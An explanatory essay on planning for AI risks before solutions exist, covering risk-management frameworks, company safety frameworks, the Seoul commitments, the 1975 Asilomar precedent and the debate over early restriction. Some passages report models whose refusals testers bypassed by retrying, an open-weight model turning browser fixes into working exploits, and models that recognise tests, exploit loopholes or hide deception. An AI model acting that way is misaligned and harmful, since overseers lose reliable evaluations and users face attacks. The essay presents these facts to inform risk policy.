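# Planning for AI risks before the answers are known, and what a workable risk-management plan contains

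## The dispute and the terms it uses

Planning for AI risk means deciding, before any disaster happens, what developers and governments will do about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Those dangers include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. Some argue that planning has to begin before anyone knows how to remove the dangers. Others reply that it is premature, or that the people warning about the dangers have never proposed anything a government or company could carry out.

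In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind discussed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast how to plan for AI risks. They disagreed about how soon to expect superintelligence, meaning AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to reach superintelligence before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) he reported a good deal of agreement. According to his summary, both guests thought the gap between their forecasts was not huge, and that society needs "a plan that actually makes sense" whichever forecast is right. They disagreed about what the plan should contain. Erdil thought it too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo expected a loss of control unless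 the AI companies slow down substantially.

### Three separate claims

Disputes about planning for AI risks often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that planning is premature, meaning that it is pointless until people know what the dangerous systems will be like or how to make them safe. The second is that the people who warn about AI have made no workable proposal, meaning one that someone could put into practice. The third is that planning has to start before the answers are known, because preparation takes time.

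The prematurity and planning-first views contradict each other, at least when they concern the same risk. Deciding between them requires comparing a safeguard's lead time (how long it takes to build and put to work) with the warning time (how long people will have between convincing evidence of a danger and the harm itself). Unworkability is a claim about the proposals made so far, and readers can test it by checking whether those proposals specify who would do what. It is compatible with either view about timing. A proposal can be detailed and properly costed and still come too early, and if every proposal so far is bad, that may be a reason to start on a better one at once.

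Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who is himself alarmed about AI, holds roughly this last position in *Being Against Handoverism*. He complained of the leading AI companies that "The Plan is No Plan", because most of their leaders do not want to let AI systems take charge of the world but have no better idea. He wanted someone to produce one. Sceptics make the same complaint about the people who warn about AI. Some proposals do exist. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A* as a thorough analysis of a policy path to delaying superintelligence, though it remains an open question whether anyone could carry it out.

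Someone who calls planning premature may mean that nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like, so a plan might address the wrong ones. They may instead mean that nobody knows the fix, so there is nothing to put in the plan. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by over 100 experts, describes a milder worry called the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. On this view, early action has drawbacks to weigh against its benefits, which is much easier to defend than the view that early planning has no point.

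The usual names for the two camps make the dispute harder to follow. "Critics of AI risk" can mean people who criticise AI because they think it risky, or people who criticise the idea that it is risky. It is clearer to call people who hold that advanced AI poses severe risks "those who warn", and people who doubt either the risk or the value of acting on it now "sceptics". These names describe positions on a particular question, and one person can take different sides on different questions. Erdil, for example, is sceptical about a pause but does not dismiss the subject, and puts the chance of superintelligence within about two years at one in five.

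### Risk, safeguard, answer and plan

Bengio and colleagues use "risk" to mean the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million and a certain loss of $5 million a year have the same expected loss, but a society may well treat them differently, so it helps to consider probability and severity separately.

A safeguard, which many writers call a mitigation, is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes such measures from the broader category of "risk treatment" in the international standard ISO 31000, which also includes passing a risk to someone else or accepting it. Insurance against a cyberattack is not a safeguard in this sense, because it may cover the victim's financial losses but doesn't make the attack less likely or less damaging.

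An answer is a method known to reduce a particular risk to an acceptable level. A plan is a statement of who will do what, when or on what trigger, with what resources, and how anyone will know whether it worked.

Suppose a health ministry faces a new virus for which no vaccine exists. It can still plan by deciding which laboratories will test for the virus, how many cases will trigger school closures, who will pay for extra hospital beds and who will check whether infections are falling. A year later the ministry has its answer, an excellent vaccine, but people go on falling ill because it has no plan for delivering it. Nobody has arranged cold storage, hired staff to give the injections or decided who gets them first.

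A recent proposal about AI resembles the ministry's first year. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarised an interview with Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center and a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The proposal specifies who should act, what they should do and when they can stop, but it lacks a solution to the problem of control. The pause would not provide one by itself, though it could prevent a model theft that would take the decision away from the companies.

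### The four parts of risk management

Other dangerous industries have had to plan for risks for decades, and their methods are the usual starting point for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the organisation SaferAI, adapts practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It builds on a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, which found five steps common to most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. The framework rearranges these into four parts. Governance is a separate part because AI has little regulation and its risk practices are young.

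Risk identification is the search for what could go wrong. Developers begin with the dangers already described in the research literature, and may leave one out only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. They then look for unlisted dangers through open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a system without keeping to set categories. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can take in very long documents. It might help with a biological weapon by using material a user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. A developer who considered only the training data would miss this risk. Finally, developers write a risk model for each serious danger, which is a step-by-step account of how the danger leads to harm, with probabilities where possible.

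Risk analysis and evaluation begins with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer or society has decided to accept. Developers then translate the tolerance into two kinds of measurable proxy: key risk indicators, for the level of danger, and key control indicators, for how well the safeguards work. The two are paired, so that if the danger reaches one threshold, the safeguards must reach another. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example. If a model solves 60% of the tasks on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, its developer must maintain a stated level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Once a developer fixes any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger threshold, safeguard threshold), the third follows. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot yet establish such links rigorously. Their example illustrates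 the reasoning and is not evidence that 60% is the right threshold.

Risk treatment means putting safeguards in place and monitoring whether they work. Containment measures control access to the model, mainly through information security. Deployment measures limit what users can do with it, for instance by filtering requests and replies. Campos and colleagues want development to stop for as long as the safeguards cannot meet the required threshold.

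Treatment also has to cover models so capable that a developer can't argue they are unable to cause harm. The developer then needs positive evidence that the models won't cause harm. Campos and colleagues use the term "assurance processes" for methods that could provide this evidence. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated one that gave strong guarantees for large language models, so Campos and colleagues asked developers for credible plans towards building them, with the assumptions behind each plan stated. A standard risk-management scheme can therefore already include plans for problems that nobody has solved yet.

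Risk governance determines who makes these decisions and who checks them. A named senior manager owns each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the managers but owns no risks, because someone with a release date to meet is badly placed to judge whether the release is safe. The board oversees senior management, and auditors from outside the teams involved test whether the arrangement works. Campos and colleagues also include disclosure to the public and regulators, and a culture in which staff can report problems without reprisal.

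They also argue that most of this work should be done before a new model's final training run, because strong security takes a long time to install and safety decisions taken shortly before a release face commercial pressure. Developers can write risk models, set tolerances and choose thresholds in advance, and can forecast a model's abilities from the computing power they intend to use. Only the measurements and the open-ended red teaming have to wait for the model. This weakens the claim that planners need the finished system before they can start. It is a less effective reply to sceptics whose doubts concern systems several generations away, because a forecast for the next model may be a poor guide to those.

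The four-part division is now common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses it to grade companies' published plans, and Bengio and colleagues write that the leading standards typically contain nearly the same parts. They also report that evidence on how well these practices work in the real world is still limited, so wide agreement on the parts does not prove that the methods reduce risk.

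### Companies, states and international agreements

A company's plan is usually a safety framework, a published document on how the developer will assess and manage severe risks from its frontier models. Governments can make such a framework a legal duty. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, while developers covered by the European Union's AI Act can show compliance by signing a code of practice that calls for one. At the international level, 27 nations agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

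The level matters because each actor controls different things. A company can halt its own training run but not a competitor's, and a state can bind the companies within its reach but has little hold over those elsewhere. This limit came up in Kokotajlo and Erdil's conversation. By Patel's account, they thought the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. Risk tolerance raises a similar difficulty. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through democratic procedures, as in aviation. They ask companies to set their own only because no regulator had done so.

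### From Asilomar to Seoul

The idea that planning should match the size of the danger gained wide support among AI researchers in 2017. That year the Future of Life Institute, which works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, brought university and industry leaders together at Asilomar. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected a long list of existing views on how to manage AI and tried to distil them into principles. One of the resulting 23 principles is that risks, especially catastrophic ones and those that threaten humanity's existence, should be met with "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution that quotes this principle, lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other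 people as signatories.

*Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) collected reservations that several researchers had from the start. The philosopher Patrick Lin asked whether "commensurate" meant in proportion to the probability, to the damage, or to the two multiplied together. Lin worried that if they were multiplied, a vast harm might dominate the result even at a probability of 0.000001%. With eight billion lives at stake, that probability gives 80 expected deaths, which is not an absurd figure. The result becomes enormous only if one also counts the generations who would never be born.

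Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the attention a risk gets should depend on how much good that attention can do, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more effort than a larger one they can't. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed the principle but feared that talk of superintelligence would distract from simpler systems with too much autonomy, such as the automated trading program that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Their objections concerned priorities and wording, and neither thought planning pointless. Soares wanted the principle to call for "extraordinary care" in developing such machines.

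In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which Campos and colleagues cite for the experts' gravest warning, that AI could lead to human extinction. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published the same year, was more practical. It described how companies could prepare for more dangerous systems by setting risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific safeguards at each one.

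Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made promises along these lines in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would state the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company planned to stay below them. The companies also promised to assign roles and sufficient resources to the work, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

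The Seoul text comes much closer to the definition of a plan than Asilomar did. It names actors, triggers and actions, and includes a duty to find the resources. But it is voluntary, and it lets each company choose its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". The companies must therefore answer Lin's question about what counts as commensurate. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025.

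## The argument for planning before the answers are known

The case for starting early has four premises. Different writers defend different ones, and a sceptic can accept some while rejecting others.

1. Some of the harms that advanced AI might cause would be permanent.
2. For some of those harms, the lead time of a safeguard may exceed the warning time.
3. Preparing costs little beside the loss that people should otherwise expect.
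4. Planning is itself a way to find answers.

If all four premises hold for a particular danger, people should start planning for it before they know how to remove it. Anyone using the argument has to make it separately for each danger, because the premises may hold for AI-assisted cyberattacks and fail for superintelligence, or the other way round.

### Permanent harms

Developers already take an irreversible step, though on a smaller scale than human extinction, whenever they publish a model's weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service, can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, permanently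 gives up these options. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Sceptics of this premise argue that societies notice most failures and recover from them. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson expects AI systems to take over roles that people hold now, such as supplier, employee or soldier, and to do harm mainly through those roles. Competition already limits such harm, since tenants can change landlords and armies hold one another in check. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Hanson grants that an AI in charge of an army could do substantial damage before its government cut off supplies, but points out that the world has long lived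 with the possibility of coups. Liability insurance can compensate bystanders. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want.

Insurance works only if the insurer can still pay after the disaster and someone survives to collect. Competition has limits too. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio doubts that a majority of well-behaved AI systems would reliably defeat a few dangerous ones, because some weapons favour whoever strikes first. An attacker could develop a pathogen in secret and release it before defenders had a cure. Hanson's taxi firm is a good reason not to plan years ahead for scheduling software, but it gives little reassurance about engineered pandemics. The premise holds despite the objection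 because it requires only that some harms be permanent.

### Lead time against warning time

Bengio argues that nobody knows when AI will match human experts at almost every mental task, and that "legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties require many years, if not decades". A government that waits until the date is certain may therefore start too late.

The best-known reply comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920. In a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, he extended the comparison, saying that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. Engineers made airliners safe through decades of fine-tuning, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. He added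 that work on the safety of superintelligence has not begun because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system.

This is a good argument against expecting answers early, but a weaker one against planning. Nobody in 1920 could have worked out how to keep a jet engine's turbine blades from cracking, but much of what keeps air passengers safe has nothing to do with engine design. By 1939, when the first turbojet aircraft flew, governments had spent years licensing pilots, inspecting aircraft and investigating crashes.

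Learning from failure also means that people get hurt. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. The method worked because each crash killed a limited number of people and left engineers alive to study the wreckage. LeCun's comparison therefore depends on AI disasters staying small enough to learn from.

LeCun's supporters can answer that developers would see a serious danger coming and stop. A commenter in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop if it could not make its AI safe. The commenter also pointed out that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". Anyone who relies on stopping already needs most of a risk-management plan, because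 people must measure the danger and someone must have the power to halt the work.

Hanson makes a different argument about warning time. He thinks early work on control would make sense if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", with a few breakthroughs lifting one system far above all its rivals. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects something like this. Hanson finds it implausible because most technologies have improved gradually. He asks why people who also reject Yudkowsky's scenario still want to start early.

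The reply to Hanson doesn't depend on a sudden leap. If a danger grows steadily over three years, a law that takes five years to pass will come too late. But gradual progress also supports Hanson's position in one way, because it makes small failures likely before large ones, and each small failure gives people evidence they can act on. The warning time is therefore longer than in Yudkowsky's scenario, and researchers can partly measure how much longer.

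### A warning time in months

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is one measurable form of warning time. When a closed model shows a dangerous skill, its developer can still restrict who uses it, but nobody can restrict the use of an open-weight model that later gains the same skill. AISI treats this lag as time for network defenders to prepare.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, depending on the skill and the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. In the summer, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025.

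In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap using an index of general ability rather than hacking. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after a closed model first reached its score. This lag at launch is a better guide to warning time than the later figure, which keeps growing until another open-weight model appears. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

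A high score does not cause harm by itself, and as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. People who trust forecasts can also begin planning before a closed model demonstrates the skill. Still, people who wait for a demonstration should expect only months of warning, which is too little time for any legislature or treaty conference to act.

Even when software companies have a fix, they can struggle to deliver it before an attack is ready. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

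Events in the same month also gave some support to people who prefer to deal with problems as they appear. After a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views on open-weight models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. Yet he read reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign of "the system working". He may be right, but the responders could react within days only because somebody had hired and trained them beforehand, so their success also supports preparing.

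### What preparation costs and what it saves

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is his reply to sceptics, who often object that an AI catastrophe is too improbable or too speculative to spend money on. Hospitals follow the same reasoning when they send many healthy emergency room patients for heart tests, because missing one heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm.

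Price also uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a far stricter limit. As a very crude upper bound, he offers commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. People who want to set the danger aside therefore carry the heavier burden of proof. Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", for dismissing the danger without coming near that standard.

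This establishes that a small probability can deserve attention. Deciding whether to pay for a particular plan takes a few more quantities. Suppose that the lead time exceeds the warning time, so that a late start would achieve nothing. Early preparation then pays when

**p × q × f × H > C**

Here *p* is the probability of the danger, *q* is the chance that the plan fits the danger that arrives, *f* is the share of the loss that a plan that fits would avert, *H* is the size of the loss, and *C* is the plan's cost. The left-hand side is the expected loss that the plan prevents.

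In an invented example, a government fears that AI will let criminals shut down hospital computers across the country. Replacing the vulnerable equipment would take 24 months and cost $1 billion, and the government expects only six months' warning. It estimates a 10% chance of the attack and a loss of $100 billion if it happens. It also estimates a 50% chance that the new equipment would be the right defence, in which case it would avert 40% of the loss. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × $100 billion, or $2 billion. That is twice the cost, so the government should start now.

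Suppose instead that the attackers will probably get in through the hospitals' suppliers, which the new equipment doesn't protect. If *q* falls to 20%, the expected saving drops to $0.8 billion and the purchase loses money. It breaks even when *q* is 25%.

A long warning can also make waiting the better choice. With 30 months' notice, the government could watch how the attacks develop, choose equipment that is sure to fit, and spend the money only if the danger appears. Waiting would have an expected saving of $4 billion and an expected cost of $0.1 billion. The table gives the net benefit of each choice compared with never preparing.

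| Chance that the plan fits | Warning time | Buy now | Wait for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | +$1.0 billion | $0 |
| 20% | 6 months | −$0.2 billion | $0 |
| 50% | 30 months | +$1.0 billion | +$3.9 billion |

*All figures are invented.*

This comparison assumes that six months of hurried work would avert none of the loss. If it could avert even 10%, waiting would be worth $0.9 billion, almost as much as buying the equipment now. The advantage of acting early is therefore clearest for safeguards that do nothing until they are complete, such as a treaty that needs every major power to sign.

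The government could also start more cheaply by spending $100 million on designs, supplier contracts and training, which would cut the remaining work to six months, and holding back the other $900 million until it sees convincing evidence. The expected cost is $190 million. With a 50% chance of a good fit, the expected net benefit is $1.81 billion. With a 20% chance, it is $0.61 billion, whereas buying everything now would lose money. The case for planning early is therefore stronger than the case for building every safeguard early, and people arguing about "acting now" often confuse the two.

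LeCun's views bear on *q*. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before it reaches superintelligence, and that enlarging today's systems will not be enough. If he is right, a safeguard that depends on the inner workings of today's language models may be useless against whatever replaces them. It can still be worth adopting against present dangers such as hacking, which involve today's models. Other preparations, such as secure computers, incident reporting and inspectors with the authority to halt a project, would suit almost any design. Bengio recommends laws that state principles and leave regulators free to adapt, as American aviation law does.

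Hanson has a different objection, about *C*. Money invested now will buy more analysis later, when people know more about what they are analysing. At a return of 5% a year, $1 billion becomes about $1.63 billion in ten years. That is a serious reason to wait if the ten years are available. But money can't recover lost time, and over a six-month warning time the same investment earns only about $25 million.

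Patrick Lin warned in 2017 that a very large *H* can outweigh even a tiny *p*, making almost any plan seem justified. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite reward or punishment should settle whether to believe in God. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny, and cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. He concedes that such opinions cannot determine policy by themselves.

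The reply deals with the probability, but *f* can still be negative. A bad rule may push dangerous work somewhere with weaker precautions, or commit everyone to a test that does not detect the danger. When the stakes are enormous, even a plan that makes matters slightly worse does enormous expected damage. Price's principle therefore gives people a reason to take the danger seriously and examine plans closely, but it does not favour any particular plan.

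### Planning as a way to find answers

Hanson's main doubt is whether people learn anything from planning early. He argues that people have usually learned to control a system by studying how it performs concrete tasks, so there is little point in designing controls far in advance.

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Nuclear regulators can calculate risks because they consider only accidents that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. AI risks are broader and vaguer. To judge whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a developer would want to know which steps it could help with, which kinds of attacker would benefit, and whether safeguards would still work if the weights were stolen. Firm answers may not come until a dangerous model exists. Mature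 risk management could take decades to develop, and Karnofsky thinks it unrealistic to halt either AI development or risk management for that long.

Karnofsky proposes that companies develop safety practices the way they develop software, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and revising it. The first safety frameworks already worked like this. Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory", and OpenAI labelled its own a beta version. Both rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold. To write one, a company must choose a test, and running the test shows whether it measures anything useful. Karnofsky would judge these documents less by their initial rigour than by how often companies revise them and whether the companies resolve the questions listed as open.

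This answers Hanson's objection for systems that exist or soon will, because the company learns from real models. Like the forecasts that Campos and colleagues recommend, it helps less with systems several generations away. Karnofsky's approach also carries a risk, because it leaves a company as free to weaken its rules as to improve them. He says that companies had published few revisions by December 2024, and that Anthropic had made many of its changes to gain flexibility. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

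Governments cannot easily revise laws, because each change means a new political fight. Karnofsky suggests that governments require companies to publish their practices and submit to outside audits while leaving the details open, set up expert institutes with limited powers, and give courts general guidance on lawsuits. How much evidence a binding rule needs is a separate question.

### Recombinant DNA and the 1975 Asilomar conference

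Biologists tried something similar half a century ago, at the same Californian conference centre that later hosted the 2017 meeting on AI. They had learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces alarm about the technique to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described her plans at a summer course. She intended to put genes from SV40, a tumour-causing virus, into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that a cancer-causing gene might spread through the population and urged Berg to stop the work. Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

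Nobody knew for certain who was right. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that leading molecular biologists published a letter in 1974 agreeing to a voluntary moratorium on further experiments. The conference met the next year to decide how research could resume. It adopted two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment, and they should match the strength of that containment as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The attendees settled on four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* describes as the meeting's most significant result.

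The participants knew that these estimates were partly guesswork. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* reports that they expected to match containment to risk by intuition at first, then re-examine the levels as knowledge and technology improved. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this basis in 1976 and began to relax them in the late 1970s, as research did not confirm the worst fears.

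Asilomar supports the claim that planning helps people find answers. Scientists could not measure the hazard without doing the experiments that created it. *Trust in Science* quotes the biologist Philippe Kourilsky, a participant at Asilomar, who described the problem as "concentric circles of ignorance". Provisional containment let researchers run the less worrying experiments first and use the results to reconsider the rest.

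Asilomar is much weaker evidence that early planning prevents disasters. The danger appears to have been small, so perhaps nothing terrible would have happened without the rules, and nobody can say that they prevented a catastrophe. That does not make the precautions a mistake, just as a year without a fire does not make it a mistake to have bought insurance.

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, before the conference met, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, founded Genentech in 1976. In the race that followed to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new regulations. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively controlled the technology during those years. Critics also faulted the conference for treating risk as a technical matter and leaving out most of the people the research might affect.

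Both cases therefore involve commercial pressure, though it is far stronger in AI. In 1974 a small scientific community could persuade most of its members to stop. Fifty years later, Karnofsky observed that the leading AI companies were not delaying their products while they worked out the risks. The biologists were also trying to keep organisms inside laboratories, whereas AI companies build models to release them, and companies that publish the weights cannot recall them.

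The biologists could relax their rules because evidence about a strain of bacteria stayed useful from year to year. But AI developers replace their models with more capable ones, and a reassuring result for one model may be weak evidence about its successor. Anthropic made this point when it introduced its safety framework, warning that its commitments would need rapid revision, unlike the "relatively stable" biosafety levels that laboratories use.

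AI systems are also harder to test than bacteria. Biologists could weaken a strain of *E. coli* and check that it died outside the laboratory. Bengio warns that what an AI system learns is so complex and opaque that developers struggle to rule out hidden intentions and deception. When a capable model passes a safety test, developers also have to ask whether it behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested.

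## How much evidence a plan needs before it binds anyone

People who support planning for AI risks may want very different things, such as a university study of whether AI systems deceive their testers, or a government ban on companies training larger models. It makes sense to ask for much stronger evidence before the ban. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the study will have wasted some researchers' time, while the ban will have kept useful technology from millions of people.

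Plans for AI risks involve four degrees of commitment, and each needs its own standard of evidence.

| Commitment | Example | What its supporters should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Study the risk | Testing models for hacking skill | A plausible way that harm could happen |
| Build the capacity to respond | Training inspectors and emergency staff | That the capacity would help against several dangers, or would take too long to build later |
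| Promise to act on a trigger | Tightening security once a model reaches a stated test score | That the test tracks the danger and the action would reduce it |
| Restrict development now | Banning the training of certain models | That the expected harm outweighs the cost, and that milder measures would not be enough |

Studying a risk needs the least justification, since the usual reason to study it is a lack of evidence. Building the capacity to respond costs more, but much of that capacity is useful whatever happens. A hospital can buy a generator without predicting which storm will cut its power. Equipment that works against only one danger needs a stronger case, including some reason to think that getting it ready would take longer than the warning would allow.

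A promise to act on a trigger is little burden if the trigger never comes, so its supporters don't have to prove that the danger will arrive. They do have to decide what happens when a test gives no clear answer, because a company that waits for proof of danger would then have no reason to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

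The test also has to track harm in the real world. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises if-then commitments for assuming that a safer model means less harm. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and confirm that it does, but long conversations with users can weaken that training. The essay compares this to the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. Officials responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

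Immediate restrictions on development require the most evidence, because they stop people who might never have harmed anyone. But supporters of a restriction shouldn't have to wait for the catastrophe they want to prevent. They could instead show that models already have a dangerous ability and that the available safeguards don't work against it.

Few sceptics object to research or better emergency services. They mostly resist rules that would stop a company from doing something, immediately or after a certain test result.

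### Steering a technology before its effects are clear

The general problem is much older than modern AI. Collingridge called it the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why. A new technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only after products built with it are widely used. By then, businesses and habits depend on it. Collingridge did not think better predictions would solve the problem. Another way to ease it is to keep a technology easy to change for longer, for example by releasing a model through a service that its developer can withdraw.

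Waiting does not always settle how harmful a technology is. Social media has had billions of users for years, and researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation systems do.

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is a faster version of the problem Collingridge raised. He worried that society would come to depend on a technology before anyone understood it. AI may also change before researchers finish studying it, so that policymakers have good evidence about last year's models but little about the current ones. Bengio and colleagues add that safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a government waits a year for more test results, it may therefore have less reason to trust them.

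They recommend no particular policy. Their writing group includes people who have argued for different answers since 2024, among them Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor.

### The case for waiting before restricting AI

Demands for evidence have already affected legislation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several examples and criticises them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kinds of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond existing computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a "high evidentiary standard", but only for "highly committal policy".

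One reason to wait is that forecasts of AI catastrophe are poor, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, so a government may not know whether a restriction would raise or lower the risk.

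Early rules can also lock in the wrong practices. If a law classes all AI in insurance as high-risk, it covers software that only reads scanned forms as well as software that decides claims. If it recognises only fully automated decisions and decisions with a person in charge, companies have little reason to develop better forms of oversight that fall between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation that can adapt, rather than no regulation.

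The third drawback of restrictions is lost benefits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's attempts to control encryption software. Officials restricted exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping. Restrictions on AI could also deprive defenders of tools for finding flaws in their own systems.

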